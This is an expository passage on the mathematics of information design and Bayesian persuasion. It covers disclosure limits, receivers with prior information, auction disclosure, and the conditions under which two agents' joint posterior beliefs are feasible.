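The optimal policy sends the same message for products with a high value and a low commission as for products with a low value and a high commission. The first kind makes the consumer willing to buy the second kind, which earns the platform a higher commission. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that a change of coordinates turns any quadratic payoff in two posterior means into the product $x_1x_2$, unless full disclosure or no disclosure is optimal. This change also alters the prior, so the best policy may reveal a weighted sum with weights that vary across the state space.

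Dworczak and Kolotilin also give a sufficient condition for the unique optimum to divide the state space into convex sets and pool each at its mean, when the payoff is smooth and the prior has a density. The condition is that no plane touches the payoff at two points with the payoff on or below the plane all along the line between them. Malamud, Cieslak and Schrimpf (2021), in *Optimal Transport of Information*, study senders limited to a finite number of messages, and prove that with smooth payoffs some optimal policy involves no randomness. They add that the policy divides the state space into convex polygons if receivers respond only to the expected state, but this fails for some smooth payoffs. For example, with a uniform state, the only optimal means for the smooth payoff $-(x-1/3)^2(x-2/3)^2$ are 1/3 and 2/3, and no division into intervals produces them.

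### Minimum and maximum disclosure

A law may require a seller to disclose at least some information, or a privacy rule may limit how much the seller can disclose. Augias and Uhe study both restrictions for a state with one dimension. The minimum and the maximum each have a curve, and the permitted distributions of posterior means are those whose curves lie between the two. (Whether a minimum can also represent information that the receiver already has is a separate question.)

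If the only constraint is a maximum on what the sender may disclose, the problem is like that of the imperfect test in the previous section, with the most informative permitted distribution in place of the prior. In the example of the buyer who faces a price of 3/4, consider a seller who may disclose at most which third of the interval contains the quality. The seller can pool the top third, which averages 5/6, with a third of the items in the middle third, which average 1/2, so that the pool averages 3/4. The probability of a sale is then $1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9$, compared with 1/2 without the limit.

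A minimum creates new extreme points, because the sender may want to disclose exactly what the law requires over part of the range. Augias and Uhe prove that an extreme curve follows one of the two bounds except on a collection of intervals, where it is straight. This result assumes that the upper bound has no kinks. Each straight piece must be one of the following:

- part of a tangent to the upper bound,
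- a chord between two points of the curve that are below the upper bound, or
- a piece with the lowest or highest possible slope.

In the last two cases, each end of the piece must lie on the lower bound or join a tangent piece. Bi-pooling fits this description because the curve follows a tangent up to the first posterior mean, a chord between the two means, and another tangent after the second.

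To find the best curve, it helps to write the sender's payoff in terms of the curve's height. For a smooth $\hat v$ on $[0,1]$, integrating by parts twice gives

$$E_F[\hat v] = \text{constant} + \int_0^1 \hat v''(x)\,I_F(x)\,dx.$$

The sender wants the curve to be high where the payoff is convex and low where it is concave. If the payoff is convex everywhere, the sender discloses as much as possible, and if it is concave everywhere, as little as possible. For other payoffs, the sender can't simply switch between the upper and lower bounds, because the curve itself must be convex. Augias and Uhe suggest using where the payoff is convex and where it is concave to guess which extreme curve is best, and they give conditions to check on each interval to confirm the guess.

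They apply the method to S-shaped payoffs and show that a stricter minimum shrinks the range of states that the sender pools. In the example with varying prices, the seller pooled all qualities above 1/4. Suppose the law requires the seller to disclose at least whether quality is above 1/2. The seller can then no longer pool qualities below 1/2 with qualities above it. The payoff is convex on the lower half and concave on the upper half, so the seller reveals every quality below 1/2 and pools the rest at a posterior mean of 3/4. The probability of a sale falls from about 0.526 to about 0.516 (33/64). The new curve is nowhere below the old one, so no buyer is worse off at any price.

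## When the receiver already has information

So far, receivers have known only the prior before hearing from the sender, but most real receivers know more. A buyer, for example, may have read a review before the seller says anything, and will combine the review with whatever the seller discloses.

Let $Y$ be the state, with distribution $G$. Let $X_0$ be the receiver's posterior mean before the sender's message, with distribution $F_0$, and let $X$ be the posterior mean after it, with distribution $F$. The receiver bases $X$ on the initial information as well as the message, so by the law of iterated expectations $E[X \mid X_0] = X_0$. Jensen's inequality then shows that $X$ is at least as spread out as $X_0$, in the same way that it shows $Y$ to be at least as spread out as $X$. For every convex function $\varphi$,

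$$E[\varphi(X_0)] \le E[\varphi(X)] \le E[\varphi(Y)].$$

The curve $I_F$ must lie between $I_{F_0}$ and $I_G$. If the receiver knows only the prior, $I_{F_0}$ is the curve for no information, so the lower bound adds no restriction and every distribution between the two bounds is feasible. *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion* (Sorokin, 2026) shows that when the receiver already has information, some distributions between the bounds are usually infeasible.

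### Same means, different knowledge

In Sorokin's example, the state is uniform on $[0,1]$ and the receiver has observed a noisy signal, L or H, of whether the state is in the lower or upper half. The probability of L is 1 for states below 2/5, 1/2 for states between 2/5 and 3/5, and 0 for states above 3/5. Overall, each signal has probability 1/2, and the receiver's initial posterior mean is 0.26 after L and 0.74 after H.

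Suppose the sender wants final means of 1/4 and 3/4, with equal probability. This target satisfies both bounds. It is no more spread out than the state, because a sender facing an uninformed receiver could produce it by revealing which half contains the state. It is also more spread out than the initial means, because it results from splitting 0.26 into 0.25 with probability 0.98 and 0.75 with probability 0.02, and splitting 0.74 into the same two values with the probabilities swapped.

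But a receiver who observed L knows that the state is at most 3/5, so no message can raise their posterior mean to 3/4. All receivers who observed L would have to end at 1/4, so their final means would average 0.25 instead of 0.26. If the sender revealed which half of the interval contains the state, a receiver who had observed L would end at about 0.228 or at 0.55, and one who had observed H would end at 0.45 or about 0.772.

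The initial means of 0.26 and 0.74 do not determine which states the receiver has ruled out. One bound guarantees a martingale coupling between initial and final means, and the other guarantees one between final means and states. Joining the two couplings gives a joint distribution of initial means and states, but it need not match the one from the receiver's actual experiment. Here it describes a different experiment, in which the signal is L with probability 0.98 when the state is in the lower half and 0.02 otherwise. A receiver who ran that experiment would also have initial means of 0.26 and 0.74 with equal probability, and revealing the half would give them exactly the target.

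### One observation at a time

The exact condition for feasibility comes from treating the receiver's belief after each initial observation as a new prior. The distribution of the state given an initial mean of $x$ is $G_x$, and the distribution of final means given the same $x$ is $F_x$. A distribution $F$ of final means is feasible if and only if there are $F_x$, each a mean-preserving contraction of $G_x$, whose average, weighted by the probability of each $x$, is $F$.

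For finitely many observations, this is the theorem for an uninformed receiver, applied once per observation. With a continuum of observations, one must also choose the couplings so that they form a single well-defined message rule. Leskelä and Vihola (2014), in *Conditional convex orders and measurable martingale couplings*, prove that this is possible. The condition assumes that the receiver's initial information affects their belief about the state only through $x$, and that the sender may observe $x$.

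This condition also shows how far the target in the example is from being feasible. After L, every final mean $x$ is at most 3/5, and its distance from the nearer of 1/4 and 3/4 is at least $\tfrac37(x - \tfrac14)$. Since the final means after L average 0.26, the average distance is at least $\tfrac37 \times 0.01 = 3/700$, and the same holds after H by symmetry. If the target is mixed with any other distribution between the bounds, and the other distribution has weight $s$, the mixture's average distance is at most $s/4$, because no number in $[0,1]$ is more than 1/4 from the nearer target value. The mixture is therefore infeasible whenever $s$ is below 3/175, or about 1.7 percent.

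### When the two bounds are enough

Sorokin proves that, if the state has a positive density, the two bounds are sufficient exactly when the receiver has *interval-partition information*. This means that the receiver knows which interval of some partition contains the state, and nothing else about it. Some intervals may be single points, and if the state is in one of those, the receiver knows it exactly. Examples include a receiver who knows nothing, one who knows everything, and one who knows only which half contains the state.

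The bounds suffice in these cases because, for an interval partition, $I_{F_0}$ touches the upper bound $I_G$ at every dividing point, so any curve between them must touch there too. The target therefore gives each interval its prior probability and mean, and within each interval it is a contraction of the prior. The sender can then treat each interval as a separate problem with an uninformed receiver.

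*Martingale Transports and Monge Maps* (Nutz, Wang and Zhang, 2022) gives a test for whether two distributions have only one martingale coupling. If $F_0$ and $G$ have only one, joining the couplings from the two bounds must reproduce the receiver's actual experiment. The test is to spread each point mass of $F_0$ over the states as tightly as its mean allows and check whether the pieces overlap. For initial means of 1/4 and 3/4, the pieces are the two halves of the interval, so only one experiment fits. For 0.26 and 0.74, they are $[0.01, 0.51]$ and $[0.49, 0.99]$, which overlap, so more than one experiment fits.

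For the converse, suppose every distribution between the bounds is feasible. Take a short interval $K$ in a region where $I_G$ is strictly above $I_{F_0}$, and consider the target that pools $K$ at its prior mean $m_K$ and reveals all other states. Pooling a short interval lowers the curve only slightly, so the target stays above the lower bound. Sorokin shows that the sender can produce this target only by giving every state in $K$ the final mean $m_K$ and revealing the rest.

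Given $X_0$, both $X$ and $Y$ have mean $X_0$, so $E[X_0(Y-X)] = 0$. Outside $K$, $Y - X$ is zero. Let $w(y)$ be the average initial mean that receivers hold when the state is $y$, and let $g$ be the density of the state. Then

$$\int_K (y - m_K)\,w(y)\,g(y)\,dy = 0,$$

so $w$ and the state are uncorrelated within $K$. This must hold for every short interval in the region. Differentiating with respect to the endpoints of $K$ shows that $w$ takes the same value at both, and so $w$ equals some constant $k$ throughout the region. Within the region, $E[X_0^2] = E[X_0Y] = E[w(Y)\,Y] = k^2$, since the mean of $Y$ there is also $k$. The initial mean therefore has zero variance in the region, which is what interval-partition information requires.

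With the noisy signal, $w$ jumps from 0.26 to 0.5 at 0.4. Suppose the sender pools the states from 0.39 to 0.41 and reveals the others. The target requires every receiver who learns that the state is in the pool to have a final mean of 0.4. But a receiver who observed L considers the lower half of the pool twice as likely as the upper half, so their final mean is about 0.398. A receiver who observed H has ruled out the lower half, so their final mean is 0.405.

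The bounds can fail even when every receiver considers every state possible, as in another of Sorokin's examples, where initial means are uniform between 0.4 and 0.6. The target leaves the outer quarters of the states unchanged and squeezes the middle half to within 1/400 of 1/2. A receiver with initial mean $x$ who learned that the state was in the middle half would expect it to be $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14(x - \tfrac12)$, which can be anywhere from 0.475 to 0.525. For nine tenths of receivers, this is outside the range that the target allows.

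Interval partitions are a narrow class. For example, a receiver who sees the state plus independent normal noise never has interval-partition information. A limit of feasible distributions is itself feasible, so any distribution between the same bounds that is close enough to an infeasible target is also infeasible.

### No such gap for full beliefs

The difficulty comes from summarising a belief by its mean. A full belief leaves nothing out, because it gives the probability of every state, including zero for those the receiver has ruled out. In *Sequential persuasion*, Li and Norman (2021) study senders who disclose information in turn. They use the fact that a sender can bring about any mean-preserving spread of the current distribution of full beliefs. Such a spread replaces each current belief with several that average to it, and the splitting lemma gives a test for each replacement.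 Each sender can therefore look for the best spread one belief at a time.

When the state is binary, the posterior mean determines the full belief, and the two bounds always suffice. This is consistent with Sorokin's theorem, which requires a density.

### Optimising between the bounds

If the sender maximises the average of a payoff $\hat v(X)$ and can see the receiver's initial observation, the simplest method is to solve a separate problem for each observation. Optimising over all distributions between the bounds gives the correct maximum if the receiver's initial information is an interval partition. Otherwise it gives an upper limit, which the sender can reach only if some distribution that attains it satisfies the observation-by-observation condition. Sorokin proves that, for every such kind of initial information, the limit exceeds the true maximum for some continuous payoff.

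A hiring example in *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure* (Guo and Shmaya, 2017) shows the gap. A theorist wants a department chair to hire a candidate whose quality $y$ is uniform on $[0,1]$. The chair gains $y - 3/4$ from hiring, and has private information that makes them optimistic with probability $y$ and pessimistic otherwise. The chair's initial mean for $y$ is 2/3 when optimistic and 1/3 when pessimistic. A distribution that puts equal probability on final means of 1/4 and 3/4 lies between the bounds, so the upper limit on the chance of hiring is 1/2.

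Suppose for now that the theorist knows whether the chair is optimistic or pessimistic. An optimistic chair will hire if told that quality is above about 0.42, and a pessimistic one if told that it is above 5/8, because each then has a posterior mean of exactly 3/4. The candidate gets the job with probability about 0.48, the highest that any policy can achieve.

The theorem also implies that the minimum disclosure rules Augias and Uhe study can represent the receiver's existing information for every target only if that information is an interval partition. If a law sets only how informative disclosure must be, the seller can choose any distribution above the minimum. But if the law prescribes a particular noisy test, it fixes the information buyers start with, and the seller may be unable to produce some of those distributions.

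### When the sender cannot see what the receiver knows

In Guo and Shmaya's own version, the theorist does not know whether the chair is optimistic. They prove that the best policy has a nested structure, in which each type of chair hires on an interval of qualities and the optimistic type's interval contains the pessimistic type's. Solving for the endpoints in this example gives approximately the following policy:

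| Quality | Who hires |
|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | Neither type |
| 0.45 to 0.66 | Optimistic chair only |
| 0.66 to 0.88 | Both types |
| Above 0.88 | Optimistic chair only |

The theorist sends the same message for the two ranges of quality in which only an optimistic chair hires. A pessimistic chair thinks very high qualities unlikely, so including them in the message for both types would do little to persuade that chair. An optimistic chair gives them more weight, so they can offset the lower qualities in the same message. The chance of hiring is about 0.45, roughly three percentage points lower than if the theorist could see the chair's type. Guo and Shmaya also show that the theorist would gain nothing by asking the chair for their type and tailoring the message to the answer.

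The same is true when the receiver's private information is about their own preferences and is independent of the state, as with the buyers who faced different prices. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2016) considers a sender who offers a menu of tests, one for each price a buyer might report. For any test and any plan for using its result, a buyer's expected gain is linear in the price. Each buyer chooses the test and plan with the highest expected gain, so that gain is a convex function of the price and lies between the gains from no information and full disclosure. Every such function is the curve of a single feasible distribution of posterior means. One test for everyone can therefore give buyers the same gains as the menu, and since the slope of the curve determines how often they buy, the seller's sales are the same too.

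This argument depends on the receiver having only two actions. Candogan and Strack (2021) show in *Optimal Disclosure of Information to Privately Informed Agents* that with more actions and $n$ possible types, a sender who gives every type the same information may get as little as $1/n$ of the best payoff. The sender can achieve the best payoff by asking the receiver for their type and then, for each answer, dividing the states into groups without randomizing. The ranges that two groups span are either nested or disjoint.

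### Bidders who know a range

For an ordinary expected payoff, the sender can avoid the two bounds by treating each observation separately. This is harder in an auction because revenue depends on how one bidder's posterior mean compares with the others'. Sorokin applies the theorem to a *second-price auction*, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. There is no reserve price, the $n$ bidders have independent values drawn from the same distribution, and each bids their posterior mean. Each bidder initially knows which interval of a common partition contains their own value, and the seller applies the same disclosure rule to each bidder separately. The two bounds are exact here, so the seller can choose the distribution of bids directly.

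Let $b(u)$ be the bid at quantile $u$ of that distribution. The expected revenue is

$$n(n-1)\int_0^1 u^{n-2}(1-u)\,b(u)\,du.$$

The weight on $b(u)$ rises to a peak at $u = (n-2)/(n-1)$ and then falls. Spreading bids apart raises the higher ones and lowers the lower ones, so it increases revenue where the weight is rising and reduces it where the weight is falling. With two bidders, the weight falls everywhere, and the seller should disclose nothing more. With three or more, the seller should reveal all values in intervals below the peak and disclose nothing more in intervals above it. If an interval contains the peak, the seller should reveal its values up to a cutoff and pool the rest.

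For three bidders, the peak is at the median. If the interval that contains it ends at quantile $\beta$, the cutoff is at quantile $3/4 - \beta/2$, or at the bottom of the interval if that is higher. With uniform values on $[0,1]$, this gives:

| What bidders initially know | Best further disclosure | Revenue | Revenue with no further disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prior | Reveal values below 1/4, pool the rest | 0.553 | 0.500 |
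| Whether their value is in the top quarter | Reveal values below 3/8, pool those from 3/8 to 3/4 | 0.509 | 0.453 |

Full disclosure gives 0.5 in both cases. The seller earns less when bidders already know whether their values are in the top quarter, because the seller can no longer pool the highest values with those just below them.

Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues (2022) study the case of uninformed bidders in *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions*. They explain the policy as a trade-off: more information helps the object go to the bidder who values it most, but also lets the winner keep more of the gain. *Information Design and Mechanism Design* (2026) describes pooling at the top as a way to sustain competition among the highest bidders, with some loss of efficiency. The policy relies on bidders being unable to learn more on their own. *Optimal Information Disclosure in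 Classic Auctions Revisited* (2026) shows that it may no longer be optimal when bidders can pay to verify their values. If values are either high or low, it is then suboptimal for any number of bidders.

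## Two agents: why each one's average is not enough

Suppose two agents share a prior of 1/2 about a binary state. Half the time, agent 1 ends up certain that the state is 0 and agent 2 certain that it is 1. The other half, their beliefs are reversed. Each agent's posterior is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it averages 1/2, and a perfect test would produce this distribution for either agent alone. But Arieli and colleagues point out that no information structure produces the joint distribution. Agents who update correctly are certain only of things that are true, and these two are certain of opposite things.

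Milder disagreement is also impossible if it is just as regular. Suppose the beliefs of agents 1 and 2 are 0.6 and 0.4 half the time, and 0.4 and 0.6 the other half. Then agent 1 believes 0.6 on exactly the occasions when agent 2 believes 0.4. For both to be correct, the state would have to be 1 on 60 percent of those occasions and also on only 40 percent of them. Burdzy and Pitman (2019), in *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions*, note that two agents' beliefs can always add up to 1 only if both are always 1/2.

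### The Agreement Theorem

Two people have *common knowledge* of an event if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Aumann (1976) proved the *Agreement Theorem* in *Agreeing to Disagree*: if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

To make "and so on" precise, we list signals, starting with the one agent 1 received. We add every signal that agent 2 might have received along with it, then every signal that agent 1 might have received along with any of those, and continue until no new signals appear. Let $C$ be the event that the agents' signals are on this list. If one agent's signal is on the list, the other's must be too. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds throughout $C$.

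If the posteriors are common knowledge, agent 1 must have the same posterior, $q_1$, after each of their signals on the list. The probability that $C$ occurs and the state is 1 is therefore $q_1 P(C)$. The same reasoning for agent 2 gives $q_2 P(C)$. Both expressions give the probability of the same event, so $q_1 = q_2$. Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because the proof is short once the definitions are in place.

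The theorem fails if each person merely knows the other's posterior. In Aumann's example there are four equally likely cases:

| Case | State | What agent 1 knows | Agent 1's belief | What agent 2 knows | Agent 2's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1 | α or β | 1/2 | α, β or γ | 1/3 |
| β | 0 | α or β | 1/2 | α, β or γ | 1/3 |
| γ | 0 | γ or δ | 1/2 | α, β or γ | 1/3 |
| δ | 1 | γ or δ | 1/2 | δ | 1 |

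Suppose the true case is α. Agent 1 knows that the case is α or β, so it knows that agent 2 believes 1/3. Agent 2 knows that agent 1 believes 1/2, because agent 1 always does. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree. But agent 2 can't rule out γ, and if the case were γ, agent 1 would not know whether agent 2 believed 1/3 or 1. Agent 2's belief is therefore not common knowledge.

If the agents take turns announcing their beliefs, the disagreement disappears. Agent 1's first announcement of 1/2 gives agent 2 no information. Both already know that the case is not δ, but agent 2's announcement of 1/3 makes this common knowledge. If the case were γ, agent 1 would have learned that from the announcement and would now believe 0. Agent 1 instead announces 1/2 again, so agent 2 rules out γ and also moves to 1/2. Liang presents a 1982 result by John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis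 showing that such exchanges always end in common knowledge of identical beliefs if each agent has finitely many possible signals.

### A bound on disagreement

Arieli and colleagues extend the Agreement Theorem to cases where one agent's signals reveal something about the other's beliefs but do not settle them. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the two agents' posterior probabilities of state 1. Choose any set $A_1$ of beliefs for agent 1 and any set $A_2$ for agent 2. Write $E[x_1; A_1]$ for the average of $x_1$ when it counts as zero outside $A_1$. For example, an agent who believes 0.8 half the time has $E[x_1; \{0.8\}] = 0.4$. In every feasible joint distribution,

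$$-P(x_1 \notin A_1,\, x_2 \in A_2) \;\le\; E[x_1; A_1] - E[x_2; A_2] \;\le\; P(x_1 \in A_1,\, x_2 \notin A_2).$$

The gap between the two weighted averages therefore cannot exceed the probability that one agent's belief is in the chosen set while the other's is not.

To prove this, note that whenever agent 1 holds a belief $x$, the state is 1 with probability $x$. Hence $E[x_1; A_1]$ is the probability that the state is 1 and agent 1's belief is in $A_1$. The same holds for agent 2. When we subtract one probability from the other, the occasions on which both beliefs are in their sets cancel, leaving

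$$P(\text{state } 1,\, x_1 \in A_1,\, x_2 \notin A_2) - P(\text{state } 1,\, x_1 \notin A_1,\, x_2 \in A_2).$$

Neither term is negative, and removing the condition "state 1" can only make each one larger. This gives both bounds.

If each agent's belief is in its set exactly when the other's is, both bounds are zero and the weighted averages must be equal. This rules out the two opening examples. The proof also works for sets of signals, and applying it to the signals that make up $C$ gives Aumann's theorem.

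In Aumann's four cases, agent 1 always believes 1/2, while agent 2 believes 1/3 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. Let $A_1$ contain only 1/2 and $A_2$ only 1/3. The weighted averages are 1/2 and 1/4, so the gap is 1/4. Agent 1's belief is in $A_1$ and agent 2's is outside $A_2$ exactly when agent 2 believes 1, which has probability 1/4. The upper bound therefore holds with equality.

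The inequalities apply to continuous beliefs too. Dawid and colleagues remark that it would seem paradoxical if agent 1's belief were uniform on $[0,1]$ and agent 2's were always one minus agent 1's. Let $A_1$ be the beliefs above 1/2 and $A_2$ those below 1/2, so that agent 1's belief is in $A_1$ exactly when agent 2's is in $A_2$. The inequalities then require the two weighted averages to be equal, but they are 3/8 and 1/8.

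Dawid and colleagues generalise this example to beliefs that are always on opposite sides of two thresholds, $a \le b$. Suppose agent 1's belief is below $a$ whenever agent 2's is above $b$, and above $a$ whenever agent 2's is below $b$, with no beliefs exactly at the thresholds. The distribution is infeasible if agent 2's belief is above $b$ with positive probability. The conclusion fails without that last condition. For example, if $a = 1/4$, $b = 3/4$ and both agents always believe 1/2, their beliefs are on opposite sides of the thresholds, but the agents agree, so the distribution is feasible. Burdzy and Pitman therefore present their own version as a correction, but it corrects only the sentence introducing Dawid and colleagues' theorem, since the theorem itself includes the condition.

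### Why the inequalities are also sufficient

Dawid and colleagues had already given a complete answer for two agents in 1995. A joint distribution of beliefs about a binary state is feasible if and only if the two agents have the same average belief and the inequality

$$E[x_1; A_1] - E[x_2; A_2] \le P(x_1 \in A_1,\, x_2 \notin A_2)$$

holds for all measurable sets $A_1$ and $A_2$, which means all sets if there are finitely many beliefs. Arieli and colleagues show that their quantitative agreement theorem is equivalent to this characterisation.

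The theorem needs only the upper bound because, when the average beliefs are equal, applying that bound to the complements of $A_1$ and $A_2$ gives the lower bound. Without equal averages, the upper bound is not enough. For example, if agent 1 always believes 0.3 and agent 2 always believes 0.5, the upper bound holds for every pair of sets, but no shared prior fits both agents. The lower bound rules this case out. When both sets contain all beliefs, the two bounds together require the averages to be equal, and their common value is the prior, $p$.

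To prove sufficiency, we have to find the part of the joint distribution that belongs to state 1. Suppose first that there are finitely many beliefs. Let $P(x,y)$ be the probability that agent 1 believes $x$ and agent 2 believes $y$, and let $P_1(x)$ and $P_2(y)$ be the probabilities of each belief separately. We look for numbers $q(x,y)$, the probability that the agents hold these beliefs and the state is 1, with

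$$0 \le q(x,y) \le P(x,y), \qquad \sum_y q(x,y) = x\,P_1(x), \qquad \sum_x q(x,y) = y\,P_2(y).$$

Given such numbers, and a prior strictly between 0 and 1, we can build an information structure by drawing the pair $(x,y)$ with probability $q(x,y)/p$ in state 1 and $[P(x,y) - q(x,y)]/(1-p)$ in state 0. We then tell each agent their own number privately. Agent 1 hears $x$ with probability $P_1(x)$, and the probability that the state is 1 and agent 1 hears $x$ is $x\,P_1(x)$, so Bayes's rule gives a posterior of $x$. The same argument works for agent 2, and the pairs have the required joint distribution.

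All these conditions are linear in $q$, so we can check feasibility with a linear program. This is much quicker than checking the inequalities one by one. If each agent has ten possible beliefs, the program has 100 unknowns, while the inequalities cover more than a million pairs of sets.

A network of pipes shows why the inequalities guarantee a solution. A pipe of capacity $x\,P_1(x)$ runs from a source to each of agent 1's beliefs $x$. A pipe of capacity $P(x,y)$ runs from each $x$ to each of agent 2's beliefs $y$, and a pipe of capacity $y\,P_2(y)$ runs from each $y$ to a drain. The pipes leaving the source have a total capacity of $p$, as do the pipes entering the drain. If $p$ units can flow through the network, they fill all the pipes at the source and the drain, and the amount flowing from each $x$ to each $y$ is $q(x,y)$.

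By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest possible flow equals the smallest total capacity of any set of pipes whose removal separates the source from the drain. To describe such a cut, let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the beliefs that stay on the source's side. We must cut the pipes from the source to beliefs outside $A_1$, those from $A_1$ to beliefs outside $A_2$, and those from $A_2$ to the drain. Their total capacity is

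$$\big(p - E[x_1; A_1]\big) + P(x_1 \in A_1,\, x_2 \notin A_2) + E[x_2; A_2].$$

This is at least $p$ exactly when the inequality holds for $A_1$ and $A_2$. If the inequality holds for every pair of sets, no cut has capacity below $p$, so a flow of $p$ exists.

For continuous beliefs, Dawid and colleagues use a theorem from Strassen's *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals* (1965). It gives the conditions under which some part of a joint distribution has prescribed totals for each variable. For posterior means, economists cite a different theorem from the same paper, on mean-preserving contractions.

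The network approach also helps with more than two states. Lang and Li (2023) extend the quantitative agreement theorem to any finite number of states and use flows to characterise the feasible distributions when each agent has only two possible beliefs.

### Two possible beliefs for each agent

The simplest application has a prior of 1/2 and two agents who each believe either $r$ or $1-r$, with equal probability, where $r$ is above 1/2. Let $c$ be the probability that they agree. Because each belief has probability 1/2 for each agent, $c$ determines the whole joint distribution:

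| | Agent 2 believes $r$ | Agent 2 believes $1-r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 believes $r$ | $c/2$ | $(1-c)/2$ |
| Agent 1 believes $1-r$ | $(1-c)/2$ | $c/2$ |

Arieli and colleagues prove that this distribution is feasible if and only if $c \ge 2r-1$.

The bound on disagreement makes the condition necessary. Let $A_1$ contain only $r$ and $A_2$ only $1-r$. The gap between the weighted averages is then $r/2 - (1-r)/2$. By the bound, this gap is at most the probability that agent 1 believes $r$ and agent 2 does not believe $1-r$. That happens only when both believe $r$, which has probability $c/2$, so $2r - 1 \le c$.

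We can reach the same conclusion by bounding the probability of error. Each agent considers the true state more likely with probability $r$ and the false state more likely with probability $1-r$. The probability that at least one of them considers the false state more likely is therefore at most $2(1-r)$. So with probability at least $2r-1$, both consider the true state more likely and agree.

For sufficiency, we solve the linear program. Let $v$ be the probability that the state is 1, agent 1 believes $r$ and agent 2 believes $1-r$. The row and column totals then determine the other three numbers:

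| Joint probability with state 1 | Agent 2 believes $r$ | Agent 2 believes $1-r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 believes $r$ | $r/2 - v$ | $v$ |
| Agent 1 believes $1-r$ | $v$ | $(1-r)/2 - v$ |

Each entry must be at least 0 and at most the corresponding entry in the first table. These conditions reduce to

$$\max\Big(0,\, \frac{r-c}{2}\Big) \le v \le \min\Big(\frac{1-r}{2},\, \frac{1-c}{2}\Big).$$

The only one of these comparisons that can fail is $(r-c)/2 \le (1-r)/2$, which is the same as $c \ge 2r-1$.

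At the limit, the agents' errors never coincide. With $r = 2/3$ and $c = 1/3$, for example, the designer gives the wrong signal to agent 1, agent 2 or neither, with equal probability in each state. Each agent's signal is right two thirds of the time, but the signals agree only one third of the time, and when they do, both are right.

The agents' beliefs are independent if $c = 1/2$, since learning one agent's belief then says nothing about the other's. This is feasible as long as $2r-1 \le 1/2$, so up to $r = 3/4$. Below 3/4, $c$ can be less than 1/2, and the beliefs can be negatively related. Above 3/4, the agents must agree more often than not. The correlation between the beliefs is $2c-1$, so it can't be lower than $4r-3$:

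| Beliefs | Lowest probability of agreement | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 2/3 or 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| 3/4 or 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Independent beliefs are not the same as independent errors. If each agent runs a separate test that is right with probability 3/4, and the tests err independently, the agents agree with probability $9/16 + 1/16 = 0.625$. Their beliefs are positively related because both depend on the state. To make the beliefs independent, the designer must arrange that the two tests are never wrong together. (The designer is free to do this, because, as Arieli and colleagues show in *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions*, there is no restriction on how beliefs are related within each state once each agent's own conditional distributions are feasible.)

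### What someone who knew both beliefs would think

The joint distribution usually does not determine what the agents would conclude if they pooled everything they knew, or even what an observer who learned only their two beliefs would conclude. That observer's probability of state 1 is $q(x,y)/P(x,y)$, and several choices of $q$ may fit the same $P$. Suppose the agents' beliefs are independent and each is either 2/3 or 1/3, so that $r = 2/3$ and $c = 1/2$. Then $v$ can be anywhere from 1/12 to 1/6. When both agents believe 2/3, the observer is certain of state 1 if $v = 1/12$, but gives it probability 2/3 if $v = 1/6$.

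If the joint distribution is feasible and has a density, at least one information structure that produces it always leaves this observer certain of the state. Dawid and colleagues call this "somewhat surprising" and derive it from a result in *Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals* (Gutmann, Kemperman and colleagues, 1991).

Dawid and colleagues show that an observer can coherently take the average of the two agents' beliefs only if the agents always agree. By the law of iterated expectations, agent 1 must expect the observer's belief to equal $x_1$ on average. If the observer's belief is the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$, agent 1 must then expect $x_2$ to equal $x_1$ on average, and agent 2 must expect $x_1$ to equal $x_2$ on average. These requirements give $E[x_1x_2] = E[x_1^2]$ and $E[x_1x_2] = E[x_2^2]$, so $E[(x_1-x_2)^2] = 0$ and the agents always agree. The same argument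 applies to any weighted average with positive weights.

### A middleman who trades with both agents

Arieli and colleagues interpret the inequalities in terms of trade in a contract that pays 1 if the state is 1 and nothing otherwise. An agent who believes $x$ expects the contract to pay $x$, so is willing to buy or sell it at that price. A middleman sells one contract to agent 1 at price $x_1$ whenever $x_1$ is in $A_1$, and buys one from agent 2 at price $x_2$ whenever $x_2$ is in $A_2$. Whether an agent gets an offer depends only on their own belief, so the offer gives them no new information.

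On average, the middleman takes in $E[x_1; A_1]$ and pays out $E[x_2; A_2]$. When both trades take place, the middleman passes the contract on and has no further obligation. If only the purchase takes place, the middleman keeps a contract that can't be worth less than 0. If only the sale takes place, the middleman may have to pay agent 1 as much as 1, and this happens with probability $P(x_1 \in A_1,\, x_2 \notin A_2)$. The middleman's average profit is therefore at least

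$$E[x_1; A_1] - E[x_2; A_2] - P(x_1 \in A_1,\, x_2 \notin A_2).$$

If the inequality failed for some pair of sets, this would be positive. But the middleman's profit can come only from the agents, and if their beliefs are correct, each breaks even on average. A distribution that violates the inequality is therefore infeasible. Conversely, suppose a distribution is infeasible. If the agents' average beliefs differ, the middleman can profit by always buying from the agent with the lower average and selling to the other. If the averages are equal, then by the theorem of Dawid and colleagues, some pair of sets would give the middleman a profit. In the network of pipes, a cut with capacity below $p$ identifies the beliefs at which to trade.

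*No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Morris, 2020) sketches a proof that derives both directions from classical results on when people with a common prior will refuse to trade. The proof covers distributions with finitely many beliefs and extends to more than two states. With three or more agents, the middleman may need more general trading schemes than buying and selling single contracts.

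### Why intervals are not enough

It would be convenient if one had to check the inequalities only for intervals of beliefs, such as all beliefs above some threshold. Arieli and colleagues show that this is not enough, using a distribution with four possible pairs of beliefs. Here is another distribution that shows the same thing, with four equally likely pairs:

| Agent 1's belief | Agent 2's belief | Probability |
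|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1/4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1/4 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1/4 |

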